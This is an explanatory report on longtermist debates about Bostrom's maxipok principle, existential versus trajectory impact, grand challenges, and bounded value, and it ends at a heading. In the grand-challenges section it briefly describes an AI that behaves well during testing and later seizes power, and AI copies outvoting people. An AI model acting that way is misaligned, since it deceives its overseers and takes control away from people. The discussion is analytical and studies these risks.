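Bostrom then pointed out that many trajectory changes, such as getting stuck for good in a radically worse state, already count as existential catastrophes. He thought the concept was most useful if the likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He accepted that it is less useful if many scenarios are about equally plausible and differ by degrees, and that we would then need "a more complicated calculation".

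Bostrom gave two reasons to expect a sharp division. The first was that humanity either goes extinct or does not, with little in between. The second was "a thought" that many civilisations, once they are good enough, would approach the best possible course over time. He did not argue for the second reason in his reply, but the case for a sharp division depends mostly on it, because the first does not distinguish between futures in which humanity survives.

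He conceded that a more careful analysis would include things the simple concept leaves out. Some futures are worse than nothing, and it is obviously important to make those less likely. Differences of degree in global values and in groups' ability to cooperate might also make the long-term outcome better or worse by degrees. He thought it promising to aim for a civilisation that we could trust to resolve moral uncertainty where possible, and to find widely acceptable compromises where not. This aim largely concerns the quality of the civilisation that survives, which was Beckstead's subject.

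Beckstead agreed that a key question was whether advanced civilisations could settle into many different states or would naturally converge on something close to the best. But he thought we would have to be highly confident of convergence before Bostrom's argument alone could justify putting existential risk first.

A calculation supports him. Suppose we are 90% confident that any surviving civilisation will reach a future worth 1, whatever we do now. In the remaining 10% of cases, its future depends on what we do now, and we could make that future better by 0.1. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, about as much as we would gain by lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Being 90% sure of convergence therefore doesn't justify ignoring the other 10% of cases, unless improving them is much harder than reducing the risk.

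### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi express the disagreement as a formula. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which people waste the time or money they control. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take x, and K_x is the expected value of the future if they take x and no catastrophe occurs. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for b.

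If a future that contains a catastrophe is worth zero, the action has an expected value of P_x × K_x and the baseline has an expected value of P_b × K_b. The difference between them splits into two parts:

change in expected value = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The first part is the action's *existential impact*, which is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value the surviving future would have had without the action. The second part is the *trajectory impact*, which is the change in the value of the surviving future multiplied by the probability that there will be one. Under Maxipok, we consider only the change in probability.

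In MacAskill and Assadi's example of how this can go wrong, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from these weapons this century falls from 1% to zero, but civilisation becomes permanently 5% less valuable.

| | No world government | Strong world government |
|---|---|---|
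| Probability of avoiding extinction | 0.99 | 1 |
| Value of the future if humanity survives | 1 | 0.95 |
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The existential impact of forming the government is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01. Its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Overall, expected value changes by

0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Maxipok recommends the world government, even though the government makes the future worse in expectation. The two options would tie if the government lowered the value of the future by exactly 1%, and any greater loss makes the government the worse choice.

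The size of the future makes no difference to this result. If the future contains 10^24 lives instead of 10^16, the gain from avoiding extinction grows by a factor of 100 million, and so does the loss from living under the world government. Bostrom's astronomical numbers are a reason to put existential risk reduction ahead of benefits that end within a century, but not ahead of a change that lasts as long as the future does.

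It stretches the definition too far to call a permanent loss of 5% of the future's value an existential catastrophe, though followers of Bostrom might say that it is one and that maxipok therefore counts it. In the discussion headed *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been*, one participant guessed that most people would call a loss drastic if it left 10% or less of the value. The same participant took another to mean by the word any loss of *at least* 10%, and a 5% loss is too small even on that reading.

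The example's assumption that the damage lasts is more doubtful. Constitutions change, and authoritarian governments sometimes relax their control. If there were an 80% chance that later generations would soon undo the harm, the expected loss would be only a fifth of 5%, or 1%, and the two options would tie. The example shows that maxipok can give the wrong answer, but how often it does depends on how many real decisions have effects this large and permanent.

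How much value it is worth giving up for safety also depends on how high the risk already is. Removing a 1% risk entirely is worth up to a 1% loss of value. Lowering the risk from 50% to 49% is worth a loss of almost 2%, because the chance of survival rises from 50% to 51%, a relative increase of 2%. Someone who thinks existential catastrophe is likely therefore has a stronger reason to accept a somewhat worse future in return for safety than someone who thinks it unlikely.

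### What the formula leaves out

MacAskill and Assadi measure value relative to a guaranteed catastrophe, so catastrophe has a value of zero in their formula. This suits the example of the terrorists, where the catastrophe is extinction. But some existential catastrophes would be much worse than extinction, such as a permanent tyranny in which most people's lives are full of suffering.

Suppose the 1% risk were a risk of such a tyranny, with a value of −4 on the scale where an ordinary surviving future is worth 1. Expected value would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−4) = 0.95 without the world government, and also 0.95 with it. If the tyranny were any worse, forming the government would be the better choice.

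The formula also gives no value to work that makes a catastrophe less bad without making it less likely. For example, making permanent tyrannies less cruel but no less likely changes neither the probability of avoiding catastrophe nor the value of the future if humanity avoids it, so both parts of the formula are zero. To include such work, we would need to add a third part, the change in how bad the catastrophe is multiplied by the probability that it happens.

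The division between the two existing parts is also partly a matter of convention. In the example, the world government raises the chance of survival by 0.01 and also makes the additional surviving futures 5% worse. The loss in those additional futures, 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, depends on both changes. MacAskill and Assadi's formula counts it in the trajectory impact. If we instead multiplied the change in survival by the *new* value of the future, the existential impact would fall from 0.01 to 0.0095 and the trajectory loss from 0.05 to 0.0495. The total would still be −0.04.

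This matters little when the changes are small, but it can matter a lot when they are large. Suppose an action raised the chance of survival from 10% to 100% and doubled the value of a surviving future from 1 to 2. Expected value would rise from 0.1 to 2, a gain of 1.9. The formula attributes 0.9 of this to existential impact and 1 to trajectory impact. Under the other convention, the figures are 1.8 and 0.1. We should therefore be careful with claims about how much of an action's value comes from reducing existential risk, though the choice of convention doesn't affect how actions compare.

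### How Dichotomy would support maxipok

Because one counterexample does not refute a rule of thumb, MacAskill and Assadi state a more exact principle, which they also call Maxipok. Under this principle, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is close to near-best on existential impact. For example, they suggest "near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close-to-near-best" 88%. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* makes a claim of the same form, that the far-future benefits of any near-best option are much larger than its near-future ones.

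Suppose the greatest overall impact and the greatest existential impact that anyone can achieve are both 100 units. An action with an overall impact of 92 is near-best, so the principle implies that its existential impact is at least 88. If the action got 45 of its 92 units from lowering risk and 47 from improving the surviving future, the principle would be false. It would also be false if the decision about the world government were one of those that matter most, since the best choice there is the status quo, which has no existential impact.

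The principle implies that the best actions all greatly reduce existential risk, but not that every action that greatly reduces existential risk is among the best. An action might remove as much risk as possible and also halve the value of the surviving future. The principle could still be true, because some other action might remove just as much risk without halving that value. A follower of maxipok who looks only at risk could not tell the two actions apart.

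Maxipok would be protected by Dichotomy, MacAskill and Assadi's version of Bostrom's remark about very good and very bad scenarios. Dichotomy concerns the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe, so it doesn't count what alien civilisations do independently. According to Dichotomy, the possible values of this difference fall into two clusters, one at or near zero and the other very high, with little probability between them, and nothing we do can move outcomes outside these clusters.

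Dichotomy does not entail the exact version of Maxipok by itself. The cluster of good futures might be wide enough to contain both the future with a world government and the future without one, and the choice between them would still matter. MacAskill and Assadi therefore add two assumptions, which they regard as fairly innocuous:

- We can meaningfully change the total probability of the outcomes in the catastrophe cluster.
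- Moving outcomes around within a cluster makes very little difference compared with the gap between the clusters.

If outcomes cluster this way, large gains can come only from moving probability from the bad cluster to the good one, which is existential impact. Trajectory impact can only shift outcomes within a cluster, so it must be small. An action that is near-best overall must therefore get nearly all of its value from existential impact.

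But the assumptions have to be stronger than they look. Trajectory impact is small enough to ignore only if differences within the good cluster are small compared with the gap between the clusters multiplied by the *change in probability* we can bring about. Suppose every good future is worth between 0.99 and 1, so that differences within the cluster are only about 1% of the gap. A project that cuts existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point gains about 0.001, while one that moves surviving futures from the bottom of the good cluster to the top gains about 0.01, ten times as much. If we could cut existential risk by ten percentage points, the gain would be about 0.1 and the argument would work.

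This makes maxipok harder to defend, since Bostrom was especially interested in tiny changes in probability. His supporters can reply that a realistic project to improve the whole of a surviving future would also have only a tiny chance of success. If both projects have the same chance of success, the one that prevents catastrophe is about a hundred times better. The argument from Dichotomy therefore needs an assumption about how easily we can achieve each kind of change, as well as its assumptions about value.

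MacAskill and Assadi do not dispute the two added assumptions but reject Dichotomy, mainly because different groups may divide up future resources and because we should be uncertain about what is valuable. If they are right, reducing existential risk may still be the best thing to do, but we cannot establish this with a calculation that ignores trajectory impact.

### Room for improvement and the chance of achieving it

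MacAskill had earlier separated survival from quality in the discussion of *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, where he complained that the term "existential risk" blurs two ways of affecting the future. If the value of humanity's future is its average value over time multiplied by its duration, we can try to increase the average or the duration. He called the first a positive trajectory change and the second ensuring civilisational survival.

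MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) uses a similar model to argue for working on the quality of the future. In this model, the expected value of the future is survival multiplied by flourishing. We can think of survival as the probability that humanity gets through the dangers ahead, and of flourishing as the share of the best feasible value that it achieves if it does.

To see how the comparison works, suppose that survival is 80% and flourishing is 10%.

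| | Survival | Flourishing | Expected value, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Humanity removes all risk | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Survivors achieve the best future | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Removing all the risk gains 2 percentage points of value, while raising flourishing to its maximum gains 72, or 36 times as much. If these inputs are anywhere near right, far more value depends on how well the future goes than on whether we survive.

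This comparison depends heavily on the 10% figure. If surviving futures instead achieve 90% of the best value on average, current expected value is 72%. Removing all the risk would then add 18 percentage points, while perfecting the future would add only 8. Anyone who expects survivors to converge on something close to the best future will therefore see little room to improve flourishing.

Even where there is a lot of room for improvement, we may be unable to use it. Somebody who holds one ticket in a lottery of a million could have a much better chance of winning, but they cannot improve it if the tickets have sold out. Similarly, perhaps the best futures require many separate decisions about values, population and the treatment of other beings to go right, and we do not know which way to push on most of them. That would explain why flourishing is low, but it would also make flourishing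 difficult to increase.

Comparing realistic steps is more useful. Because the model multiplies the two factors, raising either by a tenth has the same effect. Survival would have to rise from 80% to 88%, which means removing two-fifths of the risk, while flourishing would have to rise only from 10% to 11%. The rise in flourishing may be easier to achieve. But people who work on pandemics can at least say which pathogens they fear and check whether hospitals have better defences against them. It is much harder to identify a policy that would bring the average surviving future one percentage point closer to the best, or to find out later whether it had worked.

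MacAskill recognises that the comparison depends on neglectedness, tractability and personal fit as well as scale. In an online discussion, the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a participant called OscarD suggested to him that many more people have a motive to prevent extinction than to improve the values of the distant future. Work against extinction should then be more tractable, because it has more allies, and work on values should be more neglected. MacAskill agreed with this framing and pointed to how much the United States alone would be willing to pay to avoid extinction.

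If governments already want to prevent pandemics, a good proposal for doing so is more likely to succeed, but someone else may be about to make it. Few people work on the legal rights of digital minds, so an extra person may find easier ways to contribute there, but may find no government interested.

### The reply that a weaker Dichotomy is enough

The model also depends on where we draw the line between failing to survive and failing to flourish. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction. If it does, it has a 10% chance of reaching the best future and a 90% chance of getting permanently stuck in a worthless one. If survival just means avoiding extinction, survival is 80%, flourishing is 10%, and most of the room for improvement is in flourishing.

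But by Bostrom's definition, getting stuck in a worthless future is an existential catastrophe. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is then only 8%, and the future is perfect whenever humanity avoids it, so all the room for improvement is in reducing existential risk. Since both descriptions cover the same facts, work that makes the worthless future less likely counts as improving flourishing under the first and as satisfying maxipok under the second.

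The main reply in the online discussion of *Against Maxipok* relies on this possibility. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the two people who proposed the term "existential eucatastrophe", suggested there that many harmful lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes. The Effective Altruism Forum collects his remarks in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*.

He noted that MacAskill and Assadi's full paper openly replaces Bostrom's principle with a more precise one, but he was not sure what to make of the replacement. Even when he would have called himself broadly convinced of maxipok, he might not have accepted their version, which he considers much stronger. Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, which can be worth following even if some of the best actions break it.

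Cotton-Barratt also thinks that this choice makes Dichotomy easier to argue against. Defending such a strong form of maxipok requires a strong form of Dichotomy, which he finds relatively implausible to start with. He guesses that Bostrom would not have supported it either. This fits what Bostrom wrote to Beckstead, since he allowed that values and coordination might affect the long-term outcome by degrees, which the strong form rules out.

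Cotton-Barratt suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, which he finds more appealing. It covers only harmful lock-ins with predictable long-term effects, *most* of which, he suggests, would leave less than a tenth of the value that the future would otherwise have had. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that would use its half well and one that would not, which would leave about half the value.

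If he is right, someone who follows maxipok might miss very little. Suppose there are ten kinds of harmful lock-in, all equally likely. Nine of them leave 5% of the future's value and the tenth leaves 70%. The tenth kind accounts for about 3% of the total expected loss, so someone who worked only on preventing existential catastrophe would be addressing the other 97%.

But "most" in this claim refers to the number of possible arrangements, and their probabilities matter too. If the tenth kind is a hundred times as likely as each of the others, it accounts for more than three-quarters of the expected loss. This is plausible because people resist arrangements that would obviously ruin the future and are more likely to accept ones that seem tolerable. The strong world government is of this kind, since it reduces the future's value by only 5% and offers protection from terrorists in return.

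The weaker Dichotomy also does not cover arrangements that would make the future better than it would otherwise be. Suppose civilisation is heading for a future worth 10% as much as the best one, and a wise constitution could raise this to 20%. Adopting the constitution would double the value of the future, but failing to adopt it would not be an existential catastrophe on Cotton-Barratt's test, because the future would still be as good as it was already going to be.

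Cotton-Barratt's other complaint applies even if MacAskill and Assadi are right that some excellent actions may do little to reduce existential risk. Before giving up maxipok, he would want practical guidance on how to find those actions. He welcomes the suggestions they offer, but says they do not directly argue that people who pursue these suggestions would do better in expectation than people who follow maxipok.

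The weaker Dichotomy also makes maxipok harder to apply. People following maxipok would have to work out which lock-ins leave less than a tenth of the future's value and therefore count as catastrophes. That would mean comparing how good different surviving futures are, which Bostrom's rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

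## The proposal to work on a portfolio of grand challenges

If maxipok is the wrong rule, people who want to improve the long-run future need another way to choose what to work on. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi suggest avoiding harmful lock-in and improving any lock-in that does occur. In their account, fear of nuclear winter in the late twentieth century led scientists and philosophers to think about human extinction in general, and Bostrom then widened the subject to existential risk. Their proposal would widen it again, to what they call grand challenges.

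The wider category of grand challenges still includes preventing existential catastrophe. *Against Maxipok* says that its argument does not reduce the absolute value of that work. It claims only that some other work could be just as important, or more so.

### Two definitions of a grand challenge

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had already used the term "grand challenge" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) for a new technological or political development that forces people to make consequential decisions that are hard to reverse. They expect many such decisions to arrive close together. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total cognitive work AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster. They think that once AI contributes as much to research as people do, a century of technological progress could take less than ten years.

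To show how this would affect decision-making, they imagine that the events of the century after 1925 had happened within a decade. The first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People would have had far less time for each decision, without being able to think any faster.

The definition in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a numerical threshold instead. An event is a grand challenge if the decisions people make about it change the expected value of life that began on Earth by at least 0.1%. An earlier paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the same threshold in a footnote, where the 0.1% is a fraction of the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone has perfect moral motivation and works together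 to produce the best outcome.

The choice of scale makes a big difference. Suppose, as before, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that survivors achieve 10% of the best possible value, so the future's expected value is 8% of the best possible. A gain of 0.1% of the *best* future requires cutting extinction risk by one percentage point, since 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the threshold were 0.1% of the *current* expected value, a cut of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

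The footnote lists three ways in which the concept is broader than existential risk:

- The effect need not be drastic. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example is a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources.
- The concept depends on probabilities and not on what remains possible. A stable global tyranny counts even if a revolution could still succeed, which avoids the problem Greaves found in definitions that refer to humanity's "potential".
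- People who care only about the next few decades can use it too, by asking which developments significantly alter the value of those decades.

The example of the regime may not meet the threshold, depending on how much value survivors would otherwise achieve. If they would achieve 10% of the best possible value, a regime that wasted 1% of all resources would lose 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% of that best value. This only just reaches the threshold, so a technology that only might let the regime seize those resources would fall short. If survivors would achieve 90%, even a 15% chance that the regime would seize them would be enough.

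The two definitions also differ over reversibility, which is not part of the threshold. The difference hardly matters to people who value the whole future, because a change that later generations soon undo is unlikely to alter the future's total value by a thousandth. But someone who values only the next twenty years might count a tax law that lasts five years and is easy to repeal.

### What the threshold leaves out

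The threshold measures how much depends on everybody's decisions about a development, not how much one more person or million dollars would change. That also depends on how much work and money progress takes, whether the problem is tractable and how many others are already working on it.

Suppose that 5% of the value of the best future depends on how people handle one challenge, and that spending $10 billion on it would secure a tenth of that 5%. Suppose also that only 0.2% depends on how they handle a second challenge, but that $10 million would secure a tenth of that. The first challenge has 25 times as much value at stake, but each dollar spent on the second does 40 times as much good. Both challenges pass the threshold, and so would one that nobody could do anything useful about.

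Whether something meets the definition of a grand challenge can also depend on how we group developments. If four new weapons each account for 0.05% of the best future's value, none of them is a grand challenge alone, but "highly destructive technologies" as a group is one. The definition also doesn't specify which decisions to compare. If people will probably handle a development well anyway, handling it excellently may add little value compared with what is likely, while handling it terribly would lose an enormous amount.

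The footnote defines expected value using the probabilities an idealised observer would assign and the correct account of what is valuable. Nobody has access to either, so the threshold is best understood as a rough statement of how large a problem must be to deserve attention.

### The ten challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse list ten challenges, including one for developments that nobody has thought of yet. The classification by existential and trajectory impact in the last column of the table is this report's, not theirs, and is based on their descriptions of the challenges.

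| Challenge | Decision at stake | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | When AI systems that can outsmart people are safe enough to build and release | Existential |
| Highly destructive technologies | Whether to prepare defences before new weapons arrive | Existential |
| Power-concentrating mechanisms | Who controls automated armies and the most capable AI | Both |
| Value lock-in mechanisms | Whether today's leaders may bind all later generations, and to what | Both |
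| AI agents and digital minds | Which digital minds people may create, and what rights they should have | Trajectory |
| Space governance | Who may claim resources beyond Earth, and when | Trajectory |
| New competitive pressures | Whether rivals accept common limits on taking risks | Both |
| Epistemic disruption | Which AI tools people trust for facts and advice | Both |
| Abundance | How to share great new wealth | Trajectory |
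| Unknown unknowns | Nobody can say yet | Unknown |

The first two challenges include AI takeover and engineered pandemics, two of the main concerns of people who follow maxipok. An AI with the wrong goals might behave well during testing and seize power later. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, just over half saw at least a 10% chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and die out or permanently lose power as a result.

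Some AI takeovers would be worse than others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation for people who want to do good, MacAskill said that an AI in control might kill everyone, leave people rich but powerless, or even do something very good with the future. He therefore sees some value in giving AI systems good values as a precaution in case people lose control of them. MacAskill and Assadi's formula does not count this precaution where it only makes a catastrophe less bad.

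The Black Death killed between a third and a half of all Europeans, and an engineered pathogen could spread faster and kill nearly everyone it infected. Possible defences include stockpiles of protective equipment, systems for tracking new pathogens, and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. New weapons could also include insect-sized armed drones, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a single large aircraft hangar could hold one for every person on Earth.

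Concentration of power could cause an existential catastrophe or do less severe damage. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials, who can desert them, but an automated army would obey whoever controlled it. It would be an existential catastrophe if one ruler took over the whole world and ruined it permanently. If a few countries or companies merely gained more influence than they should have, the future might only be somewhat worse. Tools for value lock-in, such as AI systems that enforce a treaty even after every party regrets it, could also do either kind of damage.

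Decisions about digital minds mostly affect how good the future will be if humanity survives. Companies will want AI systems that are as productive as possible, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory farming, where breeders created vast numbers of fast-growing chickens that had no say in the matter. But giving digital minds political rights is also dangerous. If every copy of an AI had a vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would win elections. Rights could also make an AI takeover easier by giving AI systems more power to start with, or they could make one less likely by giving the systems peaceful ways to pursue their goals.

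The Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country with a technological lead of a few months could build solar farms around the Sun and make its lead permanent without attacking anyone. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is vague about private ownership. He thinks clearer rules might matter because voters in a leading democracy would object to breaking them, and other countries could more credibly threaten to intervene.

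The next two challenges affect how well people deal with all the others. Competition can reward the countries most willing to skip safety checks or ignore the welfare of digital minds, and pressure more careful countries to copy them. AI could make people's reasoning better or worse. In one experiment, short conversations with the language model GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for around two months. But the same skill could be used to spread falsehoods, or could make people so wary of persuasion that they ignore good advice.

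Abundance is on the list because missing a great opportunity can be as bad as suffering a disaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of technological progress would more than double average incomes, and that robot labour could raise them much further. Greater wealth might also reduce existential risk, since richer societies tend to spend more on safety.

When 80,000 Hours asked MacAskill which issues needed public advocates, he said that, apart from AI takeover and pandemics, the most important were concentration of power, digital rights, space governance and epistemic disruption. He considers human seizures of power roughly as important as AI takeover. Some critics reply that AI takeover is more important than any of the other issues.

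### Changing the timing of lock-in or its content

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi distinguish two ways to influence lock-in. One is to delay or hasten decisions that people cannot later reverse. The other is to make whatever becomes permanent as good as possible. Whether lock-in will happen at all is a separate dispute.

Most of their examples of changing the timing involve delay. Countries could agree to limit the computing power that developers use to train AI. They could temporarily ban settling space or claiming resources there. Treaties on space or digital rights could include reauthorisation clauses, under which they expire unless the parties renew them.

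MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international organisation for communications satellites, as a precedent for temporary arrangements. Its members founded it in the 1960s and agreed to renegotiate its terms within about a decade. The United States expected to have less power by then, but accepted the arrangement because it wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The precedent is encouraging but limited, since a country that expects to gain permanent control of space would have much more to lose from a temporary agreement.

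Delay helps only if people use the time well and nobody breaks the agreement. Suppose that dividing up space today has an equal chance of leading to a future worth 1 or a future worth 0.4, for an expected value of 0.7. Suppose also that ten years of discussion would raise the chance of the better future to 70%, and the expected value to 0.82. But somebody might break the agreement in the meantime and bring about a future worth only 0.2. If the chance of this is above about 19%, dividing up space now would be better.

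Reauthorisation clauses have a similar weakness, because they may let good treaties lapse as well as bad ones. If a law protecting digital minds expires because governments cannot agree on a replacement, those minds lose their protection.

Sometimes it is better to act early. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the United States and China might agree now to share power and resources, whichever of them develops superintelligence first. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to agree. It may therefore be best to agree quickly that nobody will take everything, and to leave the detailed division until people understand more.

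MacAskill and Assadi suggest improving what gets locked in by spreading power over advanced AI among several countries and companies, and by encouraging widespread moral reflection before anything becomes permanent. They also want responsible and humble people, not ideologues or would-be dictators, to design lasting institutions. *Against Maxipok* adds work on mechanisms for international coordination and on the balance of power between democratic and authoritarian systems.

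The two approaches depend on each other. A ten-year ban on claiming space resources achieves little unless people use the time to think about how to divide them, and moral reflection has little effect if the decision is made before anyone has changed their mind. But delay requires less agreement about ethics. For example, people who disagree about what the final constitution of a world government should contain may all prefer to write it later.

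### What would make this a portfolio

MacAskill and Assadi propose a portfolio of grand challenges but give no rule for dividing people or money among them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* helps with the order by recommending starting on challenges that can't be put off until advanced AI can help, but it doesn't say how much to spend on each.

Before he published *Better Futures*, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours he hoped the essays would help people with scarce resources to "target the very most important challenges". This sounds more like concentrating on a few challenges than working on a portfolio of them. But in the same interview he said he would like at least one person to become an expert on each of the less prominent topics, such as nanotechnology. These aims are compatible if the first expert on a topic achieves much more than the hundredth.

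A made-up example shows how the total good depends on how returns change with spending. Suppose a community divides its budget among three causes with productivities of 3, 2 and 1, giving them shares x, y and z. If returns are linear, so that each dollar achieves as much as the last, the total good is 3x + 2y + z. If returns are logarithmic, it is 3 ln x + 2 ln y + ln z. If they follow a square root, it is 3√x + 2√y + √z.

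| Returns to each cause | Productivity 3 | Productivity 2 | Productivity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Square root | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 33% | 17% |

With linear returns, moving a dollar from the most productive cause to any other loses value. With diminishing returns, the community should move money until the last dollar given to each cause has the same return. In the logarithmic case, that return is proportional to the cause's productivity divided by its share, so the best shares are in the ratio 3:2:1. In the square-root case, it is proportional to productivity divided by the square root of the share, so the best shares are in the ratio 9:4:1. The productivities are the same in every row, so the shares differ only because returns diminish at different rates.

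Both curved cases assume that the first dollar spent on a cause is extremely valuable, which is why every cause receives something. Some real challenges may deserve no funding for now. Others may have *increasing* returns over part of the range of spending. For example, if a campaign for a space treaty needs $10 million to succeed, two rival campaigns with $5 million each will both fail.

The best way to divide a donation also depends on what other donors give. Suppose returns are logarithmic and others have already given $60 million to the first cause and $5 million to each of the other two. A foundation with another $30 million should give about $22 million to the second cause and $8 million to the third. It should give nothing to the first, even though that cause is the most productive, because it already has more than its share. A donor with only $1,000 barely changes how much money a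 cause has, so she can treat returns as constant and should give the whole sum to whichever cause can do the most with it. A community can therefore have a diverse portfolio even if hardly any of its members do.

Uncertainty about which cause is best does not by itself justify dividing money among several. Suppose each dollar spent on one cause has an equal chance of producing 10 units of good or none, while each dollar spent on another produces 4 units for certain. Giving everything to the first cause produces 5 units per dollar in expectation, and splitting the money equally produces 4.5. The split makes the result more predictable, but predictability has no value in itself to someone who maximises expected value. Investors usually diversify because they are averse to risk, since losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help.

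Uncertainty about which cause is best can justify spreading effort across several, if people can learn from the results. Suppose one cause reliably produces 3 units per dollar, while another has a 10% chance of producing 20 and a 90% chance of producing 1, for an average of 2.9. A donor with $100 who can learn nothing more should give it all to the first cause and produce 300 units. But if spending $1 on the second cause would reveal how productive it is, she should spend that dollar first and give the other $99 to whichever cause then looks better. This produces about 468 units in expectation. Early research on neglected challenges could be worthwhile for the same reason, provided that it helps people decide where to spend more.

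The future's expected value is also the product of survival and flourishing, which is a further but weak reason to work on both. Suppose a budget could either raise survival from 80% to 88% or raise flourishing from 10% to 11%, the two steps compared earlier. Either step would make the future worth 8.8% of the best future in expectation. Splitting the budget equally would make it worth 84% × 10.5% = 8.82%, only slightly more.

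Dependence between particular challenges can matter more. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that some people want to combine all work on advanced AI in a single project, so that developers feel less pressure to neglect safety. This could reduce the risk of AI takeover but increase the risk that a small group seizes power. Any estimate of the project's productivity must include both effects, so scoring each cause separately would be misleading.

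Followers of maxipok have the same reasons to diversify, since work on pandemics and AI takeover may each have diminishing returns. They would disagree with MacAskill and Assadi about how productive each cause is. If the second cause in the example improves only the quality of surviving futures, its productivity under maxipok is zero. With logarithmic returns, the division then changes from 50%, 33% and 17% to 75%, 0% and 25%.

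## Is the value of a surviving future nearly all or nothing?

Followers of maxipok give no weight to work that only improves the futures in which humanity survives. Ignoring this work would sacrifice little value if value had an upper limit and most surviving civilisations came close to it. It might also sacrifice little if one way of using resources were so much better than the others that a civilisation either found it or achieved almost nothing. In both cases, possible futures would cluster near zero and near some very high value, as Dichotomy requires. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi examine both ideas and conclude that neither strongly supports Dichotomy.

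Both ideas need a measure of how much better one future is than another. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines one using gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as the second for certain. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, which is about as good as things would get if they went exceptionally well, has a value of 1. If a future is worth 0.8, we shouldn't give it up for a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction unless the chance of the best feasible future is above 80%.

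### An upper limit on value

Total utilitarians add up everyone's wellbeing, so for them a future with a million times as many happy people is a million times as good. A bounded version of the theory passes the total through a function:

V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Each w is one individual's wellbeing. The function f always rises with total wellbeing but never exceeds a fixed ceiling, so extra happy people always make the world better, though by less and less.

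MacAskill and Assadi show the appeal of a ceiling by describing a future they call Common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like as long as they harm nobody. They belong to many cultures, settle conflicts by bargaining, keep making scientific discoveries and have restored the Earth's environment. Animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Most of us would not exchange this future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, no matter how good the better future was.

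Refusing that gamble is hard to justify if value has no upper limit. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, our descendants could reach about 20 billion galaxies. If value is proportional to scale, even an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, and common-sense utopia is much smaller than that. A one in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would therefore be vastly better than common-sense utopia.

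A ceiling on value also deals with the St Petersburg game, an old gambling puzzle. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at 2 units of value and doubles with every extra toss. There is a half chance of winning 2, a quarter chance of winning 4, an eighth chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, yet nobody would pay everything they had to play. If value has a ceiling, the later doublings add almost nothing. The same reasoning answers the charge that Bostrom's reliance on his smallest probabilities is fanatical.

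Suppose the value of a future is f(W) = W/(W + 0.25), where W is total wellbeing measured in common-sense utopias. One utopia is worth 0.8 and ten are worth 0.98. Humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems, and a utopia around every one would be worth practically 1. Any civilisation that survives and does reasonably well is therefore worth between 0.8 and 1, while extinction is worth 0, which looks a lot like Dichotomy.

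But a ceiling on value makes the future nearly all or nothing only if it is at the right height. Suppose that all wellbeing so far totals 1 unit, that a modest surviving future would add a million more, and that k is the amount of wellbeing that gets us halfway to the ceiling. If k is 0.01, we are already 99% of the way to the ceiling, and extinction would lose at most the last 1%. Strong longtermists could then no longer appeal to the huge value that an existential catastrophe would destroy. If k is a trillion, the modest future is worth about a millionth of the maximum, and one twice as large is worth almost twice as much, so surviving futures differ greatly in value.

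In this example, k must lie between about 10 and 100,000. That range is fairly wide, but k could have been almost anything, and it is hard to see any reason to place it in that range apart from our intuitions about utopia.

### Distant populations

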